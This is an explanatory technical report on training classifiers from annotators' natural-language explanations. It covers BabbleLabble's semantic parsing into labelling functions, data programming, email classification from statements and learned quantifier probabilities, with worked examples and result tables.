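# Teaching models with natural-language explanations: from annotators' reasons to rules that label and answer new inputs

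## Why collect a reason along with a label

Supervised machine learning trains a program on examples that people, called annotators, have labelled with the right answer. One such program is a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes. An annotator usually has to read the whole input before choosing a label, and could often add a sentence explaining why the label is right. Learning from natural-language explanations is the branch of machine learning that collects these sentences and uses them in training. Much of this work translates each sentence into a rule that a computer can run on unlabelled inputs.

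An explanation here is a person's free-text statement of why an input deserves its label or answer, though the word can also mean a model's reasons for its own output. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and found that researchers use them in three ways: as extra training data for a task, as examples for training models to explain their own outputs, and as a standard for grading those explanations. This report covers only the first use, where the test of an explanation is whether a model that learns from it does better on new inputs. Researchers instead judge a model's explanation of its own output by whether people find it convincing (plausibility) and whether it matches the process that led to the output (faithfulness).

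### What a label leaves open

In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) showed annotators sentences with two names highlighted and asked whether each sentence suggests that the two people are spouses. This is relation extraction, which means deciding from a sentence whether two named things stand in a given relation. One example, from a news story, mentions Joan Ridsdale, who received a €16,000 tax bill "when her husband Gordon died". The explanation for this example is "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2", where person 2 is Gordon.

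A label without a reason carries little information. A yes/no label carries at most one bit on average, and only when both answers are equally likely. The average is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" answers. In the test portion of the spouse data, 8% of the pairs were married, so a "true" label carries 3.6 bits and a "false" label 0.12. Because most labels are "false", the average is about 0.4 bits.

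The label also doesn't show which part of the sentence mattered. The Ridsdale sentence contains an age, a job, a county, a sum of money, a death and the phrase "her husband", and the label "true" fits a rule based on any of them. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, describe the problem of working out which of an example's many features are responsible for its class as the credit assignment problem. Their classifier of film reviews had 17,744 word features. A program that sees only labels may need many sentences to learn that a tax bill is irrelevant to whether two people are married.

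The explanation specifies a phrase and where it must appear, so a computer can check any other sentence with two highlighted names against this rule. Hancock and colleagues had 22,195 unlabelled pairs for the spouse task. Trying the rule on all of them takes very little computation, and it labels every pair where "her husband" appears close enough to the second name. Some of those labels will be wrong. For example, the rule would label the pair Tom Reed and Peter "true" in the invented sentence "Tom Reed photographed Anna Brown and her husband Peter".

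The same way of counting information applies to training large language models. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines on efficient ways of adjusting such models, estimates that a model gets roughly one bit of information per attempt when it learns only from whether its final answer was correct. By that count, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits. Training on written text supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

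Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, show how large the gap between a bare label and richer feedback can be. Their learner has to find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, choosing each step from S candidates. If the feedback shows only whether the whole chain is correct, their measure of difficulty grows as S to the power L. If it also identifies the first wrong step, the measure grows as S × L, and if it gives the correction as well, as L. With ten candidates and five steps, these come to 100,000, 50 and 5, up to constant factors. The guarantees need strong assumptions. The truth must be among the hypotheses the learner considers, the learner must be able to check a hypothesis against the feedback, and the feedback must be unbiased, so that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one. An annotator's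 remark about husbands may not meet these conditions. The learner in this theory also gets comments on its own attempts, which is more favourable than getting a remark about one fixed sentence.

### From a sentence to a trained model

A computer cannot run an English sentence directly, so a program called a semantic parser translates it into a logical form, a formal expression of its meaning that the computer can evaluate. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) gives the example "What is the largest prime less than 10?", which becomes max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)). The parser builds this expression from parts. "Prime" gives the set of primes, "less than 10" gives the numbers below ten, putting the two side by side gives their intersection, and "largest" takes the maximum. Executing the expression gives 7, but the parser can translate the question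 without computing that answer.

An explanation of a label translates into something that is true or false of an input. The Ridsdale explanation could come out as:

`contains(within(person 2, 3 words), "her husband")`

Here `within` returns the text up to three words away from a name, and `contains` checks whether a phrase occurs in that text. Both are predicates, the basic operations that make up logical forms. In the Ridsdale sentence, "husband" is one word before "Gordon" and "her" is two words before, so the expression is true.

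Joined to the annotator's label, the logical form becomes a labelling function, a small program that gives an input a label or abstains. With 1 for "married", −1 for "not married" and 0 for an abstention, it is:

λ(x) = 1 if "her husband" is within three words of person 2 in x, and 0 otherwise.

The second value is 0, not −1, because a sentence without the phrase may still report a marriage ("the couple wed in 2003"), and the explanation gives no reason to answer "no". A rule's coverage is the share of inputs it labels.

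Weak supervision means training a model on many easily produced, noisy labels instead of a few careful ones. Hancock and colleagues' system, BabbleLabble, uses it to train a classifier from people's explanations, and a person's meaning can be lost at every stage of that process.

An annotator first reads a small part of an unlabelled collection and writes a label and a reason for each input. The annotator who explained the Ridsdale sentence presumably took "her" to refer to Joan but did not write that down. This omission led directly to the mistake about Tom Reed and Peter.

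The semantic parser then translates what the annotator wrote. It may lack a predicate that the explanation needs, as BabbleLabble's parser did for "the subject of the sentence". It may also fail on a paraphrase. BabbleLabble's parser could handle "X comes before Y" but not "the order of appearance is X, Y". Or the parser may return a logical form that the annotator did not mean. One sentence often has several candidate translations, so the system has to choose among them. The labelled example provides a simple check, since a rule meant to explain why Joan and Gordon are married should at least return "true" for Joan and Gordon.

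Next, the computer runs the rules on the unlabelled inputs, most of which no annotator has read. It applies them literally, so a rule that looks for the phrase "her husband" abstains on a sentence containing "her late husband Gordon", even though the rule's author would surely have accepted that sentence.

Several rules may label the same input differently. A label aggregator combines their labels into one probabilistic label, such as a 70% chance that two people are married. If several rules based on mistaken reasons happen to agree, they can outweigh a rule based on a correct but unusual reason.

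Finally, a classifier trains on the merged labels, using the text features its designer provided but not the rules. It can learn that "honeymoon" often appears with "her husband" and so label sentences on which every rule abstained. But it can just as easily learn to rely on a phrase that appears with "her husband" only by coincidence, such as "inheritance tax", and the model no longer contains the annotator's explanation for anyone to inspect.

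Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor measure here. Only 8% of pairs are married, so a program that always answers "no" is right 92% of the time but finds no marriages. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that receive a "yes". Missing a married pair such as Joan and Gordon lowers recall, while accepting an unmarried pair such as Tom Reed and Peter lowers precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The spouse test set holds 2,697 pairs, of which about 216 are married. If the husband rule alone answered "yes" to 40 pairs and 30 of those answers were correct, its precision would be 75%, its recall about 14% and its F1 about 23, which is much closer to the recall than to the precision.

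Because of this low recall, one explanation is not enough, but a few dozen may be. Hancock and colleagues' users reached comparable F1 scores 5 to 100 times faster with explanations than with labels alone. Accordingly, the free-text collections used with semantic parsers in Wiegreffe and Marasović's survey are small, with at most a few hundred explanations each. By contrast, e-SNLI, which is also used to train models to write their own explanations, covers about 569,000 examples.

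### Vague, ambiguous and inconsistent explanations

Part of the difficulty is that an explanation can be vague, meaning it has no sharp boundary. For example, "True, because 'her husband' is close to person 2" leaves unclear whether five words away still counts as close. The annotator may not have a number in mind, but a program needs either a cutoff or a score that falls with distance.

An ambiguous explanation has several distinct readings, each of which may be precise. "True, because the husband is named after person 1" can mean that his name comes after hers in the sentence, or that his parents gave him her name. Only the first reading fits Joan and Gordon.

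An explanation is inconsistent if it conflicts with another explanation or with the labelled example. Suppose a second annotator reads an obituary and writes, "False, because the sentence reports a death." The resulting rule labels the Ridsdale sentence false, which contradicts both the earlier explanation and the sentence's label. Both annotators may have been careful but disagree about whether a widow still counts as a spouse, in which case the fault is in the task description.

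The labelled example can expose a wrong reading or a contradiction. But the Ridsdale sentence doesn't help decide how far from the name a phrase can be and still count as "close", because its phrase is right next to the name.

### Earlier ways of using reasons

One example can teach more if the learner has an explanation of why it belongs to its class, an idea that goes back at least to the 1980s. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, described a method that generalises from a single example using a domain theory, a set of rules and facts about the subject. In one case, the program has to learn when it is safe to stack one object on another, and the example is a red box on a blue end table. The program proves that the box is lighter than the table. The box's volume of 1 times its density of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.1, while end tables weigh 5 by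 default. The colours play no part in the proof, so they drop out. Replacing the particular values with variables gives the general rule that anything whose volume times density is less than 5 can safely go on an end table. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, answered that this framework suited a number of systems but missed aspects of those their own group in Illinois was developing.

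The explanation in this tradition is a proof that the machine constructs from a domain theory, so it is only as good as that theory. People can write down a theory of boxes and end tables, but nobody has one for all the ways a news sentence can imply a marriage. An annotator's reason fills this gap by stating how a particular sentence implies one.

Zaidan and Eisner objected to having annotators write the rules themselves because this takes more analytical skill. In a study they cited, it also took more time than active learning, where the program selects the examples that people label. They also did not favour asking people which features matter, since a feature may be useful only in combination with others and many features mean nothing to a layperson. Their annotators highlighted the phrases in a film review that supported a positive or negative label. In their earlier timing study, marking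 5 to 11 phrases per review only doubled the annotation time. The learning method treats the highlights as evidence about the classifier's weights. It estimates how a given annotator tends to highlight, then selects weights that make both the labels and the highlights likely. With 100 training reviews per annotator, accuracy rose for all four annotators, from 70–73% to 74–77%.

Highlighting gives a solid gain for little effort, but it cannot express every reason. An annotator can highlight "her husband" but cannot add that the phrase must be within three words of the second name. Highlighting also cannot mark the absence of a word, as Hancock and colleagues point out. One of their annotators gave as a reason that "married", "spouse", "husband" and "wife" do not occur in the sentence.

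*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) introduced labelling functions, which can express both. Its introductory example is deciding whether a sentence reports that a gene causes a disease. One function looks the pair up in a database of known relations and gives few but fairly accurate labels, another uses a heuristic and gives many less accurate ones, and a third combines the two approaches. The method has no hand-labelled data, so it estimates each function's accuracy from how the functions agree and disagree across the unlabelled collection. The simplest version assumes that the functions make errors independently and that both classes are equally common. If two functions with estimated accuracies of 90% and 80% disagree about a sentence, the probability that the more accurate one is right is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.69.

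Ratner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of functions is enough for the error to shrink with the amount of unlabelled text at the same rate as it ordinarily shrinks with hand-labelled text. One demanding condition is that, once the functions' votes are known, the other features of an input must give no further information about its label. The husband rule alone fails this condition, because "wed" is still informative in the sentences where the rule abstains.

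*Snorkel* (2017), by Ratner, Bach and colleagues, was the first complete system for data programming. In a user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster with it, and predictive performance was on average 45.5% higher than after seven hours of labelling by hand. But labelling functions are programs, and many subject experts cannot write programs. The labelling system *DALL* (2026) still has to work around this obstacle, and lets users and language models define the functions through a structured configuration instead of code. The annotators on Hancock and colleagues' protein task, who knew the biology but had little programming experience, wrote their labelling functions in English.

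## Teaching email categories in words: statements as features and as probabilities

In *Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations* (2017), published a year before BabbleLabble, Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell trained email classifiers partly from English statements. Email suits this approach because a category may matter to only one person, so nobody has labelled data for it. One of their examples is a professor who wants a program to recognise emails from people looking for postdoc positions. Labelling scores of these emails is tedious, but the professor can easily say, "These inquiries usually seek a postdoc opportunity and include a CV."

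Unlike the explanation of the Ridsdale sentence, this statement describes a whole category. It comes with no labelled input to check an interpretation against, and "usually" means it can be false for some genuine postdoc enquiries. The 2017 system therefore also needs a small number of labelled emails. A 2018 system by the same researchers can work without them because it turns "usually" into a number.

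### Statements as yes/no features

Srivastava and colleagues wanted everyday categories that most people could understand and teach. Much of the Enron email collection makes little sense to an outsider, so they had 146 crowd workers write 1,030 new emails for seven prompts, such as a boss asking an employee to do something, or a reminder to oneself. In a separate task, workers looked at a small sample of emails, half of them from one category, and wrote up to five statements to teach that category. The researchers removed the work of people who did badly on a quiz, which left 235 statements, between 30 and 35 per category. Two of them are "Some reminders will have a date and time in the subject" and "Messages to friends sometimes have jpg attachments". Because workers wrote the emails to fit prompts, the categories are probably cleaner than those in a real inbox.

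The semantic parser turns "The subject contains the word postdoc" into this logical form:

`getPhraseMention(subject, stringVal('postdoc'))`

This predicate requires an exact match. Another, `getPhrasesLike`, also accepts similar wording, and `getSemanticCategory` finds things such as sums of money. The predicate `unknown`, which is false for every email, stands in for anything the logical language cannot express. About 25% of the statements need it, including "These emails are from weird addresses". People might well agree on which addresses are weird, but no predicate tests for it, so the system in effect discards the statement. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a better system would ask the user what a weird address is.

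Each statement then becomes a feature of the email, with the value 1 if its logical form is true of that email and 0 if it is false. With 33 statements about reminders, each email is represented by a row of 33 values. The classifier learns a weight for each statement from the labelled emails, whereas a labelling function in BabbleLabble votes for a label directly. A useless statement can therefore get a weight near zero, and a mistaken one a negative weight.

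### Learning the category and the readings together

The training data contain labels for emails, but not logical forms or a record of which statements are true of which emails. The parser's search keeps up to 500 candidate logical forms at a time. To choose among them, Srivastava and colleagues assume that a correct reading is more likely than a wrong one to help separate the category from other emails. For example, one wrong candidate for the professor's statement checks whether the attachment contains the word "usually", which has little to do with postdocs.

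The mathematics treats the feature values as hidden variables. Let x be an email, y its label, S the set of statements and z the row of feature values. The probability of the label given the email and the statements is a sum over every possible z. Training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

log p(y | x, S) ≥ Σ_z q(z) [log p_c(y | z, x) + log p_s(z | x, S)] + H(q)

Here p_c is the classifier, p_s is the semantic parser, and q is the current estimate of which statements are true of the email. H(q) is the entropy of q, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. The parser's probability that a statement is true of an email is the total probability of the statement's readings that are true of that email. The bound has a term for classification and a term for parsing, and both depend on q.

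An expectation-maximisation procedure raises the bound by alternating between two steps. The expectation step, or E-step, holds the classifier and the parser fixed and updates the estimate for each statement j:

q_j(z_j) ∝ exp( E[log p_c(y | z, x)] + log p_s(z_j | x, s_j) )

The expectation E averages over the values of the other statements. The value "true" gets a high probability if it makes the email's known label likely and the parser gives high probability to readings that are true of this email. The maximisation step, or M-step, then holds these estimates fixed, refits the classifier to predict the labels from them, and adjusts the parser to favour readings that agree with them.

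Suppose an email labelled as a postdoc enquiry has a CV attached, and the parser has two readings of the statement. It gives probability 0.4 to "the attachment contains 'CV'", which is true of this email, and 0.6 to "the attachment contains 'usually'", which is false. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 if the statement is true and 0.3 if it is false. The E-step computes a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for "true" and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for "false", so the probability of "true" rises from 0.4 to 0.67. The M-step then moves the parser towards the CV reading. The parser's weights belong to words and grammar rules, so the change also affects other statements with similar wording. An email with a CV that was not a postdoc enquiry would move the parser away from the CV reading.

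The bound does not depend on what the writer of the statement meant, so the procedure favours a wrong reading that happens to separate the few labelled emails well, just as it would favour the right one.

### Results with ten labelled emails

Srivastava and colleagues trained each classifier on ten labelled examples and averaged the F1 scores over ten random draws. The table shows the averages over the seven categories for some of their methods, all of which use logistic regression, a standard classifier that adds up weighted features.

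| What the classifier uses | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Single words of the email | 45.5 |
| Single words and pairs of adjacent words | 48.7 |
| A score for how well each statement matches the email's text | 41.9 |
| Only the statements about specific keywords, selected by hand | 52.2 |
| All statements, with learned readings | 59.8 |
| All statements, with readings annotated by hand | 64.1 |
| Learned readings plus single words | 64.9 |
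| Hand-annotated readings plus single words | 69.5 |

The paper's main result is a 30% relative improvement in F1, which is close to the 31% gain over single words (59.8 against 45.5). The improvement is 23% over word pairs and 15% over the keyword statements. The keyword statements make up only about 30% of the collection, so a good part of the benefit comes from people naming telltale words, which an ordinary email filter can already use.

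Scores also varied widely by category. The score was 89.8 for announcements of office policy but only 35.1 for requests to an employee, below the 42.9 that keyword statements alone achieved. Such requests may concern anything, so it is hard to see how a general statement could describe them.

The parser's logical form exactly matched the hand annotation for only 30% of statements, compared with 63% for a parser trained on annotated logical forms and 1% for an untrained one. Yet correct readings would have added only 4.3 points of F1, partly because many mismatches hardly change the result. Looking for "postdoc" anywhere in the email gives nearly the same answers as looking for it in the body, and in about 5% of cases the two logical forms were fully equivalent. The statements also overlap, so one can make up for a bad reading of another. Someone who only wants their email sorted can therefore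 tolerate these errors, but F1 doesn't measure whether the program follows the reason they gave.

### Turning "usually" into 0.70

The 2017 system ignored words such as "always" and "usually". It translated the statement that spam emails are "rarely from a yahoo or gmail address" with a plain `not`, which makes it false of any spam that does come from Gmail. Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2018), in *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification*, made these words the main source of information. They call them quantifiers, by which they mean adverbs and determiners of frequency, and assign each a probability:

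| Assigned value | Words |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | never |
| 0.10 | seldom, rarely |
| 0.20 | occasionally, few |
| 0.30 | some, sometimes, frequently |
| 0.40 | many |
| 0.50 | half, often |
| 0.60 | majority, most |
| 0.70 | likely, usually, typically, generally, normally |
| 0.95 | always, all, definitely, certainly |

The researchers chose these numbers by intuition. On a poster about the same work, Srivastava and colleagues call them "purely subjective" and list slightly different ones, with "rarely" at 0.05 and "many" at 0.30. Some choices are debatable; for example, many speakers would put "frequently" closer to "often" than to "sometimes".

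The parser extracts from each statement an attribute of the email, a label, a quantifier, and the type of claim that connects them. From "emails that I reply to are usually important" it should get the attribute "replied to", the label "important", the quantifier "usually" and the type P(y | x), the probability of the label given the attribute. From "I often reply to important emails" it should get the same attribute and label, but the type P(x | y), the probability of the attribute given the label. The third type is P(y), as in "I rarely get important emails". The parser identifies the type with a small classifier based on clues such as word order, the passive voice and the position of "if" or "that". Srivastava and colleagues trained the classifier on 80 sentences about classes of animals and used it unchanged in every domain.

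The system thus needs no labelled emails, but someone still has to supply a list of trigger words for each new domain, and possibly some statements annotated with logical forms. It also ignores every statement without a quantifier, such as "Emails from my boss are important". This is a weakness because only about a third of the statements in the 2017 email collection contain a quantifier, and people may leave it out precisely when they feel sure.

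The difference between P(y | x) and P(x | y) is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an inbox has 1,000 emails and its owner replied to 200 of them. "Emails that I reply to are usually important" becomes the constraint

E[important and replied] − 0.70 × E[replied] = 0

where E stands for the expected number of emails according to the classifier. The classifier should therefore treat 140 of the 200 answered emails as important. The constraint leaves the other 800 open.

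"I often reply to important emails" becomes

E[important and replied] − 0.50 × E[important] = 0

Now half of all important emails should be among the answered ones. This alone doesn't determine how many emails are important, since there could be 400 with 200 answered, or 50 with 25 answered. Even a classifier that finds no important emails satisfies the equation. Combined with the 140 important answered emails from the other statement, it implies 280 important emails, 140 of them unanswered. If the parser wrongly treated the statement as a P(y | x) claim, it would instead require 100 of the 200 answered emails to be important, which contradicts the owner's other statement.

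### Training on constraints, including contradictory ones

Constraints like these concern totals, and a classifier has to decide about single emails. To connect the two, Srivastava and colleagues use posterior regularisation, a method from Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*. Let X be the unlabelled emails, Y their unknown labels and θ the classifier's weights. Let Q be the set of all probability distributions over the labels that satisfy every constraint. Training maximises:

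J(θ) = L(θ) − min_{q ∈ Q} KL(q ‖ p_θ(Y | X))

L(θ) measures how well the model fits the data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL term penalizes the classifier according to the distance between its predictions and the nearest set of predictions that follows the advice.

The procedure again alternates between two steps. The E-step starts from the classifier's current predictions and finds the closest distribution that satisfies the constraints. Ganchev and colleagues show that it can do this by multiplying the current probabilities by an exponential factor and rescaling. For the single constraint about answered emails, it multiplies the odds of "important" by the same number for each of those 200 emails. If the classifier had given all of them a 50% chance, the number would be 7/3, and each would rise to 70%. The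 M-step then trains the classifier on these probabilities as if they were labels.

The advice does not specify which 60 of the answered emails are unimportant. The classifier can distinguish among the answered emails only by using other statements or its other features.

People also give advice that cannot all be followed. If the owner of the inbox adds, "I rarely get important emails", the classifier should find 100 important emails in total, although the statement about replies already requires 140 among the answered ones. No distribution satisfies both constraints, so Q is empty and J(θ) has no defined value. Ganchev and colleagues deal with this by allowing slack, meaning that a solution may violate the constraints at a cost. Srivastava and colleagues use a squared penalty:

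J′(θ, q) = L(θ) − KL(q ‖ p_θ(Y | X)) − λ ‖E_q[φ] − b‖²

E_q[φ] contains the constraints' values under q, b contains their target values, and λ sets how heavily differences between the two are penalized. Training used λ = 0.1 and ran for 20 rounds of the two steps.

If only the penalty mattered, the best compromise in the example would be 120 important emails, all of them answered, with each statement off by 20. The KL term pulls the result towards the classifier's current predictions, so the actual solution would differ somewhat. Allowing statements to be off also reduces the effect of a badly chosen probability, which is important when the probabilities are guesses. But the penalty treats the two statements equally even if one is more reliable, and the owner never learns that they conflict.

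### Results on shapes, emails and birds

The most detailed test used 50 artificial tasks in which a classifier sorts geometric shapes into "selected" and "other" by attributes such as colour and size. Workers studied labelled samples and wrote an average of 4.3 statements per task, for example "Selected shapes occasionally have a yellow fill". The classifier trained on these statements and unlabelled shapes was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% for random guessing and 83.1% for the best possible classifier, which knows how the data were generated. Logistic regression on eight labelled shapes reached 73.7%, so one statement helped roughly as much as two labels. This is a modest benefit, especially as the workers had to study labelled shapes before writing the statements.

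Srivastava and colleagues also gave the parser's output and the quantifier probabilities to an older method that handles only claims of the type P(y | x). It reached 65.9% with the probabilities and 59.8% without them. The comparison supports their decision to distinguish types of claim, though the older method also trains differently from theirs.

Two further variants test how much the quantifiers contribute. Giving all quantifiers the same average probability, so that "always" and "never" mean the same thing, reduced accuracy to 54.5%, barely better than chance. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1, which keeps the direction of a statement but drops its strength, gave 67.9%, so the finer gradations added about seven points. Small changes to the probabilities made little difference.

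Other people who read the same statements without seeing any examples scored 73.4%, significantly below the program's 75.1%, though the researchers warn that tiredness could be one reason. The people who had written the statements after seeing examples scored 80.2%. Most of the program's clear failures came from incorrect statements or from parsing errors, such as a missed negation or the wrong type of claim.

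Despite the paper's title, the email test used labels. Some of the seven categories had very few statements with quantifiers, so Srivastava and colleagues combined the statements with ten labelled emails, as in 2017. The new system beat both the 2017 system and the older constraint method in six of the seven categories. This suggests that the strength of a statement is useful in addition to its content, but it does not show that statements alone are enough to classify email.

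The third domain was 10 species from a collection of bird photographs, with 60 examples per species and 53 attributes such as beak shape. Sixty workers wrote an average of 6.1 statements, such as "Birds in the other category rarely ever have dagger-shaped beaks". Without any labels, the system consistently did better than the older constraint method and was competitive with logistic regression trained on ten labelled birds. The collection already listed each bird's attributes, so the system did not have to recognise a dagger-shaped beak in a photograph.

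A follow-up, *Learning to Ask for Conversational Machine Learning* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2019), combines statements and labels more systematically. It adds a term for labelled examples to the objective and multiplies the rest by 1/n, where n is the number of labels, so that statements count for less as labels accumulate. The program can also ask its teacher for a label, for an explanation, or to confirm that it has understood an explanation correctly. Asking for confirmation could catch a misreading before it affects the classifier, which neither earlier system could do.

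### What people's quantifiers turned out to mean

Srivastava and colleagues used the labelled shapes to compare the assigned probabilities with how people had used the words. For each statement containing one of six quantifiers, they calculated how often the claim was true in the data. If someone wrote that selected shapes are "rarely" red, for example, they calculated the share of selected shapes that were red.

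The measured values for "rarely" and "often" were close to those the researchers had assigned. The value for "likely" was much higher than its assigned 0.70. "Sometimes" varied so widely that the researchers thought no single number could represent it well. These figures depend on both what people meant by a word and how accurately they had judged the sample, so a wide spread may not come from the word alone. The researchers kept their original values in the experiments because fitting them to the labelled data would have given the system an unfair advantage.

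The system worked fairly well despite these mismatches. One likely reason is that it depends more on the order of the quantifiers than on their exact values. Later work on learning the values also suggests this.

### Learning the values from data

Ghosh, Menon and Srivastava (2023), in *LaSQuE*, a paper that first appeared as a preprint in December 2022, let a model learn what each quantifier is worth. Their model doesn't produce logical forms. It uses a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and so gets three scores for each pair of an input and an explanation: s_e for entailment, s_c for contradiction and s_n for neither. If the explanation mentions a label and its quantifier has the value p, the labels receive these scores:

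label mentioned: p·s_e + (1 − p)·s_c + s_n/|L|

every other label: p·s_c + (1 − p)·s_e + s_n/|L|

|L| is the number of labels. Take "a mushroom is usually poisonous if it has pungent odor", with "poisonous" and "edible" as the labels, and suppose a pungent mushroom gives s_e = 0.8, s_c = 0.1 and s_n = 0.1. With p = 0.70, "poisonous" scores 0.64 and "edible" 0.36. Without a quantifier the model sets p to 1, and the scores are 0.85 and 0.15. An unhedged statement thus has the strongest effect here, whereas the 2018 system ignored it.

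At p = 0.50, the value for "often" in the 2018 list, the formula gives all labels the same score, so the explanation has no effect. Below 0.50, the explanation counts against the label it mentions. But if only one mushroom in twenty is poisonous, learning that pungent mushrooms are "often" poisonous should make a pungent one considerably more suspect. The 2018 constraints handle this case better because they fix the share of pungent mushrooms that are poisonous and do not compare it with one half.

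Ghosh and colleagues tried three ways of learning p. The model started from the 2018 values and adjusted them, started from random values, or learned with a penalty for putting two quantifiers in the wrong order. The last method uses only the ranking in the 2018 list, for example that "likely" is stronger than "often". For a quantifier i that should be stronger than j, the penalty should be log(1 + exp(p_j − p_i)), which shrinks as p_i rises above p_j. The paper swaps p_i and p_j, presumably by mistake, since that would make the penalty smaller for the wrong order.

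They tested these variants on artificial tasks from *CLUES* (2022), a benchmark by Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava that pairs tables of data with explanations. Each model had to classify inputs from tasks it had not trained on. A model that used the same entailment scores but ignored quantifiers was right 54.7% of the time. Accuracy was 56.9% when the model learned quantifier values from a random start, 59.7% when it started from the 2018 values, and 59.9% when it learned from the ranking. Starting from the 2018 values helped, as expected, because the benchmark's designers had used them to generate these tasks from templates. The model that learned from the ranking matched that accuracy with roughly three levels of strength, giving quantifiers values above 0.95, around 0.7 or close to 0, with little distinction within each group.

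On real classification tasks, with explanations written by people, the model at first did no better than competing models because it had too few explanations to learn from. It improved after training on the artificial tasks and then moving from two-way to many-way classification. Its accuracy was then 12.7% higher, in relative terms, than that of the model without quantifiers. The quantifier values account for only part of this gain, because the order of training and a mechanism that gives some explanations more weight than others also contributed.

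The best version had 125 million parameters and reached 61.9% on 16 unseen tasks. T0-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, got 47.9% with the explanations in its prompt and 49.5% without them. In the preprint, Ghosh and colleagues had reported the opposite effect for T0-3B, with adding explanations raising its score from 49.2% to 52.6%. This reversal makes it hard to tell whether models of that generation could use explanations in a prompt.

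Learned values may not match the 2018 list. *Zero-Shot Classification by Logical Reasoning on Natural Language Explanations* (2022) describes a model that learns how much certainty to attach to each explanation. Its average certainty for explanations with a given quantifier had a correlation of only 0.271 with the quantifier's 2018 probability. The model gave "likely" a relatively low value, although people describing shapes had used the word for claims that were true more often than its listed probability.

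Part of the disagreement may come from the subject matter. LaSQuE uses the same value for each quantifier in every domain. Ghosh and colleagues point out that "usually" does not have quite the same effect in "pungent mushrooms are usually toxic" as in "people who smoke regularly usually suffer from cancer". They suggest representing each quantifier by a probability distribution, as Srivastava and colleagues proposed in 2018.

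## Turning explanations into labelling functions: BabbleLabble

The 2017 email system needed labelled emails to learn how much weight to give each statement, but BabbleLabble estimates this from unlabelled text. Hancock and colleagues also use the labelled example behind each explanation to check whether the program interpreted the explanation correctly.

One news sentence begins "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen were spotted". The annotator labelled the pair as married and wrote, "True, because the words 'his wife' are right before person 2." A human reader takes "right before" to mean immediately before, but "right" can also be a direction, and a program can't determine from the explanation alone which sense is meant.

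### Producing every possible reading

BabbleLabble's parser returns every logical form that its grammar allows, whereas most semantic parsers try to return only the correct one. Later components select among these forms. The grammar has 200 rule templates and needs no training. Hancock and colleagues collected 500 explanations of spouse labels from crowd workers, then added support for the most common predicates to the grammar. They used the same grammar for news articles and biomedical abstracts.

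Lexical rules in the grammar turn words into symbols, unary rules turn one symbol into another, and compositional rules combine several symbols into one. In "label false because X and Y are the same person", lexical rules turn "X" and "Y" into arguments and "are the same" into a test of equality. Compositional rules then join the arguments into a list, combine the list with the test to form a condition, and combine the condition with the label to form a complete labelling function. The parser starts with short parts of the sentence, moves on to longer ones, and keeps every combination that fits a rule.

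The parser may also skip words, as it does with "person" in this example. Skipping helps it cope with typos and unfamiliar vocabulary, but it also produces wrong readings when the skipped word matters. The Brady explanation yields these two candidates:

`1 if "his wife" is in left(person 2, distance 1), else 0`

`1 if "his wife" is in right(person 2), else 0`

Here `left` and `right` return the text on either side of a name. The second candidate treats "right" as a direction, presumably by skipping "before".

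### Filtering out wrong readings

The semantic filter runs each candidate on the example its explanation came from and discards the candidate if the result differs from the annotator's label. In the Brady sentence, "his wife" is to the left of person 2, so the first function returns 1 and the filter keeps it. The second returns 0, an abstention, so the filter discards it, which resolves the meaning of "right" without further annotation.

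The semantic filter removes a wrong reading only if that reading is false of the example. Another sentence mentions someone called Kane twice, and the annotator wrote, "False, because person 1 and person 2 in the sentence are identical." One candidate function checks whether the two names are identical. Another ignores "are identical" and checks only that both names occur in the sentence. That is also true of the Kane sentence, so this candidate passes the filter. But both names in every pair come from the same sentence, so it would label all 22,195 unlabelled pairs "not married".

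The pragmatic filters compare the candidate functions' labels on the unlabelled inputs and remove functions that give every input the same label, duplicate another function's labels, or correlate closely with others. For example, an explanation that two people's last names differ can become either "the last words are unequal" or "it is not true that the last words are equal". These two functions label every input identically, so the system keeps only one.

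If several readings of an explanation remain, BabbleLabble keeps the one with the lowest coverage. For example, it would choose "his wife" immediately before a name over "his wife" anywhere before it. Keeping only one reading stops an explanation from contributing several similar votes, but it can lower recall if the annotator meant the broader reading.

The table shows what happened to the candidates from 30 explanations for each of three tasks. The Spouse task is the one about married couples. In the Disease task, the classifier decides whether a sentence suggests that a chemical causes a disease, and in the Protein task, whether it suggests that a kinase, a kind of enzyme, acts on a protein.

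| | Spouse | Disease | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate functions | 156 | 102 | 122 |
| Correct before filtering | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Removed by the semantic filter | 19 | 34 | 44 |
| Removed by the pragmatic filters | 118 | 40 | 58 |
| Functions left | 19 | 28 | 20 |
| Correct after filtering | 84% | 89% | 85% |

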